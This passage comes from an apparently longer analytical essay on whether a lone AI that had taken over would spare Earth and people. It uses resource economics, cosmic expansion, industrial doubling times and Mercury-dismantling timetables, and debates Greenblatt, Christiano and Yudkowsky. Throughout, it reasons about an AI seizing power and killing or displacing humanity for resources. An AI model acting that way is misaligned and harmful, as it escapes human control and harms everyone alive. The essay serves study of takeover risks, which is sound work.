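Hotelling also described the opposite waste. When prospectors found a new oil pool, each landowner drilled along the boundary of his property before the neighbours could drain the oil from under him. Many derricks went up almost overnight, at $50,000 or more each, and large amounts of oil and gas escaped because nobody had time to build storage. A sole AI would avoid that waste and might well do less damage for each tonne it extracted, but it would have no reason to extract fewer tonnes.

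### The value of waiting before an irreversible act

An owner may also wait to learn more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this in 1974, using the example of wilderness that a developer could build on but never restore. Their idea is called "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It arises only if the future is uncertain, the decision cannot be undone and the owner can learn something by waiting.

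Fraser and colleagues retell an example by the economist Partha Dasgupta, in which an owner wants to drain a wetland that would be expensive to restore. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that draining it is worth $100,000 whether she does it this year or next. In a year, she will learn whether the undrained wetland is worth $180,000 or nothing, which are equally likely. If she has to make a final choice today, she should drain it, since the undrained wetland is worth only $90,000 on average. But if she waits a year, she can keep the wetland if it proves valuable and drain it if not. That option is worth $140,000 on average, or about $133,000 in today's money at 5% interest, which is about $33,000 more than draining now.

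If a neighbour has a one-in-four chance of seizing the wetland during the year, the value of waiting falls from $133,000 to $100,000, the same as the value of draining it today. At any higher chance, the owner does better to drain it today, and she will sometimes destroy a wetland that she would have wanted to keep.

The same idea appears in the study of company investment as the "option to wait". *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two are related. In standard models, a company with no competitors waits until a project is worth well over its cost, in case the market turns. Competition reduces this caution until companies invest as soon as a project is barely profitable. Property developers, for example, build much earlier if they expect that someone else would otherwise build first. But if latecomers can copy a pioneer's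 discoveries for free, each company may wait for another to go first. This exception seems unlikely to protect Earth from competing AIs, because an AI that waited might find nothing left to take.

This is the best economic argument that a sole AI would treat Earth more carefully than competing AIs would. It requires only that the AI be unsure whether it might want people later, not that it like them. It is also the only one of these mechanisms in which an owner gains from waiting because it has no rivals.

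Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting assumes information arrives with time, whether or not the owner develops the land. If an AI learned mostly by building more computers, and needed Earth's materials to build them, waiting would teach it little.

### What an intact Earth is worth to an indifferent AI

For an AI indifferent to life, most of the terms in the waiting rule are zero. Forests and populations grow, but the AI has no use for the growth, and iron in the ground doesn't grow, so g is zero. If its hold on the planet is secure, h is zero as well. If we ignore any information it could get from living things, b is also zero, and the rule becomes 0 ≥ r. Having no rivals therefore removes a reason to hurry but doesn't give the AI a reason to wait, since waiting is only as good as using Earth if r is zero and worse otherwise.

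During industrial expansion, r would be large. Binder's doubling time of 1.2 years means growth of 78% a year, about ten times the growth rate of young redwoods. An AI could leave Earth's materials alone at that stage only if they did not limit its growth. At first they would not, because an industry the size of today's needs only a small part of the planet. Most of Earth would be idle for several doublings even if nobody decided to spare it.

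Ore left in the ground can be mined later, but sunlight that the AI does not collect this year is lost for good. Leaving Earth unused is in this respect like leaving a hotel empty, because the owner can never sell last night's rooms.

Larger supplies elsewhere are not by themselves a reason for an AI to leave Earth alone. As Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI can harvest both those supplies and Earth.

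If growth had slowed and the AI cared almost equally about the near and far future, r might be close to zero. A very small b would then be enough for the AI to leave Earth alone. The slight concern for people that Greenblatt thinks AIs might have would matter, as would slight curiosity.

In *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to future AIs, Kanad Chakrabarti (2025) appeals partly to curiosity. He argues that an AI about to turn planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now, and should keep its options open until it has. It might be able to bring humanity and its ecosystems back after destroying them, but that could take more resources than sparing them. He adds that people are a real example of an intelligent species that evolved, and so a source of data for an AI that expects to meet others.

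The weakness of this argument is that information can be copied. An AI that had recorded what it wanted to know would no longer face an irreversible loss, which is one of the three conditions for waiting to have value. Some of the recording would take few resources. A human genome takes up about 0.8 gigabytes, so storing one for each of eight billion people would take about six billion gigabytes, a small part of the storage that exists today. If there are about nine million species of plants, animals and other complex life, a gram of tissue from each of a thousand individuals per species would weigh 9,000 tonnes, which one modest cargo ship could carry.

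Genomes and frozen tissue don't show how a rainforest works, how children learn to talk or what eight billion people know. To study those, an AI would need living examples for years or decades. But a few reserves or sealed habitats might be enough, even if factories filled the rest of the planet, much as zoos keep animals whose forests are gone.

Information therefore gives a sole owner a reason to wait until the record is good enough, and a weaker reason to keep a sample alive after that. If collecting it took longer than the roughly nine doublings industry would need to overheat the planet, the wait could give people meaningfully more time. Competing AIs would be just as interested in the information, but if one of two equal competitors stopped growing to collect it while the other doubled, its share of all industry would fall from a half to a third.

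## What delay costs a patient sole owner

The waiting rule counts against leaving Earth alone mainly because r, the return on using resources at once, is so high during industrial expansion. But no industry can double every year forever. If a sole owner pauses for a month while its industry is doubling annually, then until the doubling ends it has about 6% less industry than it would have had. It still ends up with nearly the same total once it has claimed everything within reach, just a month later. So the high r matters little to a patient AI, one that values a gain in a billion years as much as the same gain today. By pausing, it loses only what went out of reach during that month.

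### How much goes out of reach

Galaxies go out of reach because the space between them is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Light that leaves Earth today towards a distant enough galaxy will never arrive, because the gap widens faster than the light can cross it. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that light leaving now can eventually reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light years away. There are about 20 billion of these galaxies, and they make up the reachable universe for a probe that travels at almost the speed of light.

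Each year the boundary moves in by one light year. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the share of the volume lost is three times the share of the radius lost:

3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^−10

That is one part in 5.5 billion a year, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. Counting galaxies gives the same answer, because a shell one light year thick at that distance contains about three galaxies.

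| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 part in 66 billion | a quarter of one |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5.5 billion | 3 |
| 3 years | 1 part in 1.8 billion | 9 |
| 1 million years | 1 part in 5,000 | about 3 million |
| 1 billion years | about a fifth | 3 to 4 billion |

Probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as probes travelling near light speed. But Ord finds that a delay loses nearly the same share of the reachable galaxies at any speed above 2% of light speed.

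Losses would be uneven around these averages, because galaxies cross the boundary in groups and clusters. Most one-month delays would lose the AI no galaxies, but a few would lose it a whole cluster. The galaxies it loses are the ones it would have reached last. Light leaving now would reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion, but it would need roughly 400 billion years to reach those that a one-year delay puts out of reach. By then most stars like the Sun will have burned out.

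A delay also wastes starlight, because the AI arrives everywhere a little later. The Sun has about 5 billion years of fuel left, so each year of delay wastes about one part in 5 billion of its remaining light. An AI that could run only on starlight would lose perhaps twice as much as the table shows. If it could turn matter into energy, the lost starlight would hardly matter, because stars radiate less than a thousandth of their mass.

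This assumes that dark energy, the unexplained cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If it weakened enough, the expansion would stop accelerating and no galaxy would go out of reach. If it strengthened, the expansion would eventually tear galaxies apart, which would give the AI a deadline. Ord reports that measurements fit a constant density to within about 10%. A one-month delay would probably lose the AI little in any of these cases, since even the deadline would most likely be billions of years away.

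### How long it would take to spare people

Christiano, in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessed that an AI could increase its resources by one part in a trillion to one part in a billion by killing people. At the rate calculated above, a trillionth corresponds to a delay of two days and a billionth to five and a half years. His guess that keeping Earth liveable would take closer to a month than a year falls inside that range.

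Soares argued in the same discussion that burning the biosphere would speed an AI up enough to reach extra galaxies. By his own estimate of the energy in plants and animals, burning them would save at most about ten days, enough to reach an extra twelfth of a galaxy.

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would slow an AI's expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. Replying to a commenter, he described one way to do it. The AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, move people into them, pausing where necessary so that they survived the journey, and then continue expanding. Sparing Earth would mean doing more of the growth in space, which he thinks would take less than three years and probably less than one. The option he considers that uses the fewest resources is to scan people's brains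 and run them as software. That might take a trillionth of all resources, equivalent to a two-day delay.

These are guesses about logistics on a scale nobody has attempted, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort. But they could be badly wrong without changing the answer much for a patient AI. If sparing Earth delayed the AI by thirty years instead of three, it would lose one part in 180 million.

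After the delay, an AI would give up almost nothing by letting people stay. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Leaving people the Sun permanently would mean giving up one of them, whereas a one-month delay loses the equivalent of at least 15 billion. Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI leaving a gap for Earth in a Dyson swarm would lose 4.5 × 10^−10 of the energy it collects from the Sun. As it reached more stars, that loss would shrink towards zero as a share of its total energy.

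If industry doubled every year, one of two equal competitors would lose 2.9% by pausing for a month. That is about two billion times the sole owner's loss of one part in 66 billion.

### Impatience

Suppose the sole owner has a discount rate of 1% a year, so that it values anything it gets next year 1% less than the same thing now. If it postpones its whole plan by a month, it loses a twelfth of 1% of the plan's value, or one part in 1,200. That is about 50 million times the cosmic loss.

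| Discount rate per year | Time for a gain to lose half its value | Cost of a month's delay | Cost of a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 1 part in 66 billion | 1 part in 5.5 billion |
| 0.0012% | 58,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 83,000 |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 69 years | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 100 |
| 10% | 7 years | 1 in 120 | 1 in 10 |

The second row is there because Greenblatt says that slight concern for people would not protect them if an AI lost much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. An AI could look tens of thousands of years ahead and still be too impatient by that standard.

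An impatient AI also gives little weight to the distant gains that made a month's delay seem minor. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a gain a thousand years from now is worth about one 23,000th of the same gain today, and a gain a million years from now is worth practically nothing. The AI therefore ignores other galaxies and cares almost only about the solar system and the nearest stars.

Greenblatt accepts that impatience would undo his argument, and Christiano lists it among the reasons an AI might kill people. But Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less likely to seize power, because much of the value to them would be gone by the time they finished the takeover, and they would be more willing to accept an early deal with people.

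This seems right for very impatient AIs. If a takeover took five years, an AI that valued everything half as much for each year of delay would lose 97% of the value of taking over. An AI with a discount rate of 1% a year would lose only 5%, which would hardly deter it, but it would still give up nearly a thousandth of everything it valued by waiting one month for people. Greenblatt gives about a 30% chance that AIs would sacrifice more than that. The worrying range is therefore around 1% to 10% a year, where an AI is patient enough to take over but too impatient to wait afterwards.

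In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković give several reasons to expect patience. They argue that discounting future gains makes sense in a dangerous world, where one may not live to enjoy them, but that an old and secure civilisation has little to fear. They also expect only patient civilisations to take on projects that last millions of years. And a mind that runs as software could switch itself off while it waits, so the reward would seem to arrive at once.

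The first reason applies less well to an AI that has just taken over than to a civilisation millions of years old. An AI that thought it had a 1% chance of losing power each year until it spread beyond Earth would treat a delay much as if it had a 1% annual discount rate. The last reason can also work in reverse. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person would live through 83 years in a month if it stayed awake, and it would probably have to keep at least part of itself awake to run its factories.

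### A tiny share or whole galaxies

People disagree about whether a loss of one part in 66 billion is small, even for a patient AI. In absolute terms, a month's delay means losing between two and two hundred stars for every person alive.

Ord (2020) takes the relative view in *The precipice*, arguing that humanity need not rush to the stars because "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters". He reasons that a delay can allow improvements that apply to everything. If waiting a year made a civilisation one part in 5 billion more likely to survive, or improved what it did in each galaxy by that proportion, the gain would make up for the delay.

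In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom calculated that each second of delay in settling nearby galaxies forfeits a vast number of potential human lives. He nevertheless concluded that anyone who cared about those lives should put safety far ahead of speed, since cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On Ord's figures, it would be worth about fifty million. But Bostrom was writing about risks to the whole future. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues that AIs which replaced humanity could still spread across the universe, so the loss of humanity to them would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive but not astronomical in Bostrom's sense.

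Both arguments work because the delay brings some benefit. The only benefit an AI gets from sparing Earth is whatever value it places on people, and the dispute is over how that compares with the value of a galaxy.

A commenter on the Redwood Research notes thinks Greenblatt is wrong to infer that an AI that cares slightly about something would spend a slight share of its resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI that cared slightly about Earth and a great deal about what it could build in a galaxy would take the galaxy, however many others it already had. Another commenter said that spending a fixed fraction on something regardless of the absolute amount is a human quirk, which a highly capable mind would probably not share because it would make that mind worse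 at most other things.

Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means something stronger, which is being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources even after learning that one is extremely rich. He agrees that an AI might prefer people to survive and still let them die to gain a galaxy, but he would not count that as enough caring. He also agrees that an AI interested only in how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favour the people already using some of it. But he thinks many minds are not like that, and that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

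Christiano argues for the relative view by pointing out that human societies spend more than a trillionth of their income on all sorts of things they care little about, such as respecting gods they doubt exist. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Yudkowsky replies that the billionaire Bernard Arnault would not give a stranger $77 just because it is the same share of his $170 billion as the sunlight reaching Earth is of the Sun's total output.

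The examples do not really conflict. People spend small shares of their income on things they care about slightly and nothing on things they don't care about, so a small share makes spending easier but isn't a reason to spend. We can't tell from these examples whether the share or the absolute amount would matter to an AI that did care slightly, because nobody has ever had to choose between a modest kindness and 25 billion stars.

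Suppose an AI values every galaxy equally and values humanity's survival as much as a tenth of one. It would not wait a month, because it would lose a quarter of a galaxy by waiting. Now suppose instead that each doubling of its holdings brings it the same added satisfaction, so each further galaxy matters less the more it has. The month's delay, a loss of one part in 66 billion, would then reduce its satisfaction so little that even the faintest concern for people would outweigh it. Nobody knows which case would be closer to the preferences of an AI that had escaped human control, and that affects whether it would wait more than any of the estimates of delay do.

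An AI that cared more about people in general would not necessarily spare those alive now. *The astronomical sacrifice dilemma* describes a superintelligence that faithfully tries to create as much human value as possible with the energy in the universe. Since some of that energy is lost with every second of delay, the superintelligence would have a reason to use the atoms of people alive now to help create far more people later.

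In the discussion under his notes, Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic. He put the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to use more than one ten-billionth of their resources to keep people alive at roughly 35%. He thought trade with aliens, or with distant agents whose choices the AIs could only predict, was about 75% likely to give them enough reason, provided that the AIs took such bargains seriously and nobody offered more for something else. One ten-billionth of their resources would cover a delay of about six and a half months. That is ample for Greenblatt's shelters but might not be enough to spare Earth.

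### Collecting matter and spending it

The loss from delay comes from reaching galaxies late. That loss doesn't determine how soon an AI should use the resources it has collected, and there is a case for using those resources very late.

Sandberg and colleagues start from Landauer's principle, a law of physics under which erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The same energy therefore erases more bits when it is colder. The faint radiation that fills space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will stop cooling, at around 3 × 10^−30 degrees. A joule would then allow about 10^30 times as much computing as it does today, and the mass of Earth alone could power more computing than the whole observable universe could now. They suggest that old civilisations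 may have collected their matter early and gone to sleep until the universe is cold. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers.

A sole owner with this plan would have a strong reason not to use up Earth soon. It could even leave the Sun shining, since Sandberg and colleagues find that the fuel that stars burn during the wait is too small a loss to be worth preventing. In a year, Earth absorbs sunlight equivalent to about 42,000 tonnes of matter, which the Sun radiates every hundredth of a second.

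People would not be free under such an owner. The sleeping civilisation would leave machines to stop newcomers from wasting its resources, for instance by banning the launch of self-copying probes. The plan also needs something close to a single owner. Sandberg and colleagues assume the civilisation has settled its internal conflicts, because otherwise some part of it could start early and use what the others were saving.

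The physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel and the economist Robin Hanson think the reason for sleeping is mistaken. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), they point out that a computer can use any two objects at different temperatures to erase bits, instead of dumping its waste heat into the radiation of deep space. Heat flowing from the hotter object to the colder one can drive an engine that does the erasing, and the colder one absorbs the disorder. The number of bits the pair can erase depends on how far the objects are from reaching the same temperature, not on how cold space is, so an AI gains nothing by saving this capacity for later.

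Bennett and colleagues find that waiting helps only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference within it. They add that the cooling of space is another reason to seize as much matter as possible, even matter that can no longer supply energy. With a little of this matter, a civilisation could build a large box and trap some of the cold radiation of space inside. The temperature difference between the box and the civilisation's own warmer matter would drive an engine, without the civilisation having to sleep first.

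Their argument looks sound, and it removes most of the benefit of sleeping. But if matter yields the same amount of computing whenever the AI uses it, a patient AI has no reason to hurry either. Under both papers, then, a patient AI would collect matter early but have no reason to use it early. An AI that controls the solar system has in effect already collected Earth, because the planet is not going out of reach. A patient AI would need to take Earth apart early only if the material helped it reach other galaxies sooner.

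It might not have to launch at the first opportunity. Sandberg gives a rule for when a delay is worthwhile. A probe that leaves d years later but travels at v₂ instead of v₁ arrives first over a distance L if:

L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

With L in light years and speeds as fractions of the speed of light, the left side is the travel time saved in years. The longer the journey, the smaller the speed gain that justifies waiting. To make up for a year's delay, a probe bound for the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, would need 400 times the speed gain of a probe travelling a billion light years.

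For a sole owner that wants as many galaxies as possible, the required improvement is smaller still. The volume it can reach grows with the cube of its probes' speed, so probes faster by one part in 200 billion would make up for a month's delay. If the AI could keep improving its designs while it paused its factories to spare people, the pause might not reduce the number of galaxies it could reach. Once its probes were as fast as dust and radiation in space allow, further delay would reduce that number, because the probes could get no faster.

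By the same logic, even a sole owner has a reason to gather some nearby material before it launches. Sandberg finds that expanding close to home first is worthwhile even without competitors, because the extra energy makes the later probes faster.

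## Whether Earth would be used first because it is nearest

Sandberg wants a civilisation to gather material from neighbouring stars before it launches its fastest probes. An AI that had just taken over would have much closer material on Earth. Nearly all its factories, robots, power plants and computers would be there, along with the mines, ports and power lines that supply them. Even with no rival to hurry it, the AI would find it easiest to build its next factory beside the last one.

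### Cheap deposits first

The economist Orris Herfindahl showed in 1967 that someone who owns several deposits normally does best to empty the cheapest one before opening the next. Suppose an AI needs a tonne of iron this year and another next year. A tonne near its factories takes 10 hours of machine work to dig up and deliver, and a distant tonne takes 100. The total is 110 hours in either order, but starting with the near tonne leaves 90 more hours this year for building machines. If the AI's industry doubles every 1.2 years, as Binder estimated, those 90 hours grow into about 160 by next year.

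This argument applies even to an AI with no rivals, but it depends on growth. If machines could not build more machines, the AI would gain nothing by postponing the harder digging. The incentive to use the nearest resources first would therefore be strongest during industrial expansion, while people still lived on Earth.

Later economists found exceptions. Murray Kemp and Ngo Van Long showed in 1980 that an owner who cannot store or invest what he digs up may open an expensive deposit early to keep his supply steady. Tracy Lewis showed two years later that this exception disappears if the owner can turn the resource into productive capital, as an expanding industry does with iron. In 1998 Jean-Pierre Amigues and colleagues found that a source that never runs out, but supplies a limited amount at a time, can be worth using before a cheaper deposit is empty. Sunlight is such a source, so an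 AI would have a reason to put collectors in space early, but it would probably keep its mines on Earth running too.

Earth's ores are also unusually good. Hot water moving through the crust has gathered copper, zinc and gold into rich veins, and the Moon, which is very dry, has hardly any such veins. *We Colonize The Sun First* (Hanson, 2020) gives another reason for industry to stay near Earth. Businesses have gained a lot from being close to one another for centuries, while they spend only a few percent of their income on energy and raw materials. The more robots gain from being close together, the longer their economy will stay near Earth, even if other places are much more attractive in other ways.

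Hanson nevertheless expects industry to leave Earth eventually. Earth has plenty of matter, which robots can recycle, but its energy supply is limited and energy cannot be recycled. He therefore thinks a growing robot economy would run short of energy and cooling long before it ran short of materials, and would then move close to the Sun, taking most of its matter from Mercury. Some of his readers thought industry might move first to the giant planets, which have hydrogen for fusion, but in either case the growth would start on Earth.

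### Three ways of using up a planet

"Using Earth" can mean projects of very different scales, from building industry on its surface to blocking its sunlight with collectors around the Sun or taking the planet apart for its material.

| Stage | Power involved | Doublings above present energy use | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry on the surface | 10^16 to 10^17 watts | 9 to 12 | Heat, lost farmland and pollution |
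| Collectors around the Sun | 4 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^26 watts | 37 to 44 | Loss of daylight, unless the AI leaves a gap |
| Taking Earth apart | The Sun's whole output for at least a week | Beyond 44 | No planet left |

Waste heat from surface industry alone could kill people. After nine doublings, an industry would use 1.2 × 10^16 watts, and its waste heat would eventually warm the planet by about 7 °C. Pulling all of Earth's material apart against its own gravity takes about 2.5 × 10^32 joules, which would take some 660 million years at that power. An AI that could take the planet apart in any reasonable time would therefore already have used enough power to make Earth uninhabitable, unless it had done most of its growing somewhere else.

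The swarm would affect people only near the end of its construction. When it caught 1% of the Sun's light, Earth would dim by about 1%, but fewer than seven doublings later the planet would be dark. If the collectors orbited closer to the Sun than Earth does and used the energy there, their waste heat would still reach Earth as infrared, which might keep the planet warm but could not grow crops. If the AI sent the energy elsewhere, for instance by launching probes, Earth would also freeze.

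### How soon the surface could fill up

*The industrial explosion*, written by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, gives two estimates of how fast robots could multiply with today's technology if AIs did all the thinking. The first starts with American factories, which in a year produce goods worth about half as much as their buildings and machines. If everything they made went into more factories, the stock of buildings and machines would double in about two years. Better management by AIs might make that two to four times faster.

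Their other estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000. Working day and night at twice the pace of an average labourer, it would do about $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But a robot population that doubled that fast would need new factories within weeks, and the expense of building them in a hurry raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheaper design and management reduce that to about a year.

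They call the work a rough note and put less weight on the robot calculation. They are also not entirely consistent, since one passage in the appendix puts the first doublings at "a few years". Still, Binder's much more detailed calculation also came out close to a year. All three results assume robots that can do every physical job, which nobody has yet.

The doubling time would probably shrink as production grew. In other industries, costs have halved after every one to ten doublings of output, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate of robots to double after every one to five doublings of their number. If the growth rate started at one doubling a year and doubled after every three doublings, the first nine doublings would take five and a quarter years instead of nine. The next three, which would bring Earth to the point where the oceans are no longer stable, would take four and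 a half months. At the fastest rate of learning in their range, the first nine doublings would take two years, and at the slowest, seven.

Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could fall to days or weeks at the end of that range. They point to fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, and rats, whose populations take about six weeks. These comparisons show that some self-copying things with brains can multiply that fast, but not that a machine able to rebuild a whole economy could. Davidson and Hadshar themselves say that fruit flies may be too simple.

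They also estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run about 10^14 humanoid robots, or 12,000 for each person alive, if each robot used as much power as a human body. Together the robots would use 10^16 watts, almost exactly the level reached after nine doublings. A sole owner that filled Earth with industry this fast would leave people less than a decade, and competitors could hardly go faster, since the machines would limit the speed in either case.

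### For industry in space, Earth is the expensive deposit

Under Herfindahl's rule, the cheapest deposits are used first, but which deposits are cheapest depends on where the ore is needed. Ore beside a factory on Earth is cheap for that factory, while anything in space first has to lift the ore out of Earth's gravity.

| | Earth | Mercury | Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass compared with Earth's | 1 | 1/18 | 1/81 |
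| Energy to send a kilogram away for good | 63 megajoules | 9 megajoules | 3 megajoules |
| Energy to take the whole body apart | 2.5 × 10^32 joules | 1.8 × 10^30 joules | 1.2 × 10^29 joules |
| Time the Sun takes to radiate that much | 7 to 8 days | 79 minutes | about 5 minutes |

Mercury also gets nearly seven times as much sunlight per square metre as Earth does. So an AI that wanted to build collectors around the Sun would have good reason to start there, whether or not it cared about people.

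Earth makes up only about one part in 450 of the mass of the eight planets, nearly all of which is in Jupiter and Saturn. But it holds half the mass of the four rocky planets, and an AI that needs iron and silicon can reach rock much more easily than whatever lies deep inside a giant planet. After using up Mercury, the Moon and the asteroids, it would have only Venus and Mars left to use before Earth.

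Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out a timetable for taking Mercury apart. They wanted to show that a civilisation could spread to other galaxies with modest effort, which makes it more puzzling that nobody has seen any aliens. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet. Machines use a tenth of the power to throw rock into space, and the rest goes to processing the rock or is lost as waste. Half of the rock becomes collectors, which take five years to make and put into orbit. A third of the sunlight they catch reaches Mercury as useful power, which lets the machines dig faster.

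Under these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material mined in the last four years. Each collector takes five years to make, but once working, it recovers the energy used to launch its material in about three days. The available power grows from about 3 gigawatts to about 10^24 watts, doubling roughly every eight months. If each collector took one year to make, with the other assumptions unchanged, dismantling the planet would take about ten years.

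The blogger thequantummilkman writes in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that this kind of study is fun but easy to criticise, and heat is an obvious problem. To radiate away all the energy the plan spends on processing and waste during those last four years, Mercury's surface would have to be at about 13,000 kelvin, more than twice as hot as the surface of the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling the planet's core as a worry, but their timetable doesn't include a limit on heat. An AI could process the rock in space or build launchers that waste much less, but 31 years still looks optimistic for the whole planet.

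Waste heat would also limit how fast Earth could be taken apart. The work would need at least as much energy as the Sun puts out in a week, but shedding the waste heat could take far longer than a week. If the machines launching rock into space wasted only a tenth as much energy as they gave to the rock, and Earth's surface radiated that heat away at 1,000 kelvin, the work would take about 27,000 years. Huge radiators might shorten that a lot. Even so, the planet would probably still exist long after its surface had become deadly.

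An AI might not need to take any planet apart to catch the Sun's light. Armstrong and Sandberg think the collectors would most likely be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. An iron film that thin around the whole Sun, at Mercury's distance, would have a mass of about 3 × 10^20 kilograms, which is about a thousandth of Mercury's mass and less than half a percent of the Moon's.

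If an AI launched that much from Earth within ten years, with launchers that wasted as much energy as they gave to their cargo, the launchers would release about 550 times as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, and the surface would settle above 1,000 °C. If the AI kept the heat below the nine-doubling mark, the launches would take 55,000 years. An AI would use the Moon or Mercury for most of a swarm out of self-interest, because building it quickly from Earth would melt its own factories.

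Earth has to supply only the first machines. One square kilometre of the collectors Armstrong and Sandberg describe would weigh about 4,000 tonnes. That is 27 loads for Starship, the rocket SpaceX is developing, although landing the machines on Mercury would take several times as many flights.

### How much industry is already leaving

As of late 2026, computing is the only heavy industry with serious plans to leave Earth. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), Google announced a project to put its AI chips into orbit in November 2025, and SpaceX then asked US regulators to approve up to a million data-centre satellites. A Chinese group had twelve computing satellites in orbit and had run one of Alibaba's language models on them. The attraction is power, as Hanson would expect, because a solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as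 much energy as it would at a good site on the ground.

Launch cost is the main obstacle to putting data centres in orbit. Sending a kilogram to orbit costs about $1,500, and Forethought estimates that data centres in space would cost about the same as those on Earth if that fell to around $100. SpaceX would need to reuse each Starship about ten times to reach that price. Forethought's researchers expect this within three to five years if the rocket's development stays on track, though they doubt that orbit will hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030. The consultancy BCG is more sceptical, putting the present cost premium at 2.5 to 3 times. It thinks orbital data centres are unlikely to compete on cost even after realistic improvements.

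*SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) reports that computing in orbit could arrive by 2027. *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (Tech Times, 2026) gives the power of SpaceX's first satellite design, AI1, as 150 kilowatts. A million such satellites would use 150 gigawatts, less than 1% of humanity's present energy use, and people would have made them on Earth from Earth's materials. An AI that took over in the next few years would therefore have almost no industry in space that could grow by itself.

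### What starting elsewhere would cost

In the discussion under the notes for Redwood Research, one commenter argued that an AI would have to choose early between going "full steam ahead", starting its swarm with material from Earth, and leaving Earth mostly working for people while it built up from the Moon and then Mercury. The commenter had not calculated the difference but thought it might be very large, because delays in space would be harder to get around. Greenblatt replied with his estimate of less than three years, and probably less than one.

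Neither of them showed how they got there, but the size of the delay depends mainly on what share of the AI's industry is already in space when it stops growing on Earth and how fast industry in space doubles. If a tenth is in space, that tenth has to grow tenfold to match the original total, which takes about 3.3 doublings.

| Share of industry in space when growth on Earth stops | Doublings to catch up | Delay if industry in space doubles every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every month |
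|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.2 years | 8 months | 1 month |
| 10% | 3.3 | 4 years | 2.2 years | 3 months |
| 1% | 6.6 | 8 years | 4.4 years | 7 months |

Greenblatt's estimate of a three-year delay is consistent with an AI that has already moved a tenth of its industry to space and grows as fast as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. His estimate of "probably less than one" year would require industry to double faster or the AI to move more of it first. The commenter is right that the delay could be long if the AI stopped too early, with almost nothing in space.

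However, the table probably overstates the delay. Factories on Earth could keep making machines for space after the factories stopped multiplying, and an AI that kept growing on Earth would still have to ship its machines out eventually. Travel adds little to the delay, since the simplest route to Mercury takes about three and a half months.

An AI also has some room to grow on Earth. After five doublings, its industry would use 32 times as much energy as people do today, and the waste heat would warm the planet by only about 0.4 °C. The loss of farmland and clean water and the effects of burning fuel could become problems much sooner than the heat, so an AI that spared people would still have to choose carefully where and how to build. But it could use the time those doublings take to send the first factories to the Moon and Mercury.

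A patient sole owner that delayed for four years would lose about one part in 1.4 billion of everything it could reach. If one of two equal competitors fell 3.3 doublings behind by delaying, its rival would end up ten times its size, and its share of all industry would drop from a half to 9%. Of the ways to spare Earth, moving industry away is perhaps the one where having no rival matters most. It protects the climate as well as human lives, but it takes years, and a competitor that waited that long would fall too far behind.

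### Earth's part in a race to the stars

Sandberg's finding that it helps to gather nearby resources first is not clearly a reason to take Earth early. In the 200-light-year race Sandberg describes, the weaker group won by collecting matter from neighbouring stars for at least seven years. Expanding at 55% of the speed of light, it would reach nearly four light years in that time and gather about one more solar system's worth of material.

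He assumes that both groups can turn any matter into energy, so most of the useful matter is in stars. Earth has about three millionths of the solar system's mass. An AI with that technology would want the Sun and neighbouring stars, and using Earth would make almost no difference to it in such a race.

An AI without that technology would need even less from Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that six hours of the Sun's output could launch two fusion-powered probes to each of 760 million galaxies. Each probe would weigh 15 tonnes, and together they would weigh as much as a cube of rock two kilometres on a side.

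An early start depends on having collectors around the Sun soon, so Earth matters to the race chiefly as a place to build the first machines. Sandberg's result gives an AI a reason to use Earth's factories heavily for a few years, but hardly any reason to dismantle the planet.

### Why an indifferent owner would use it anyway

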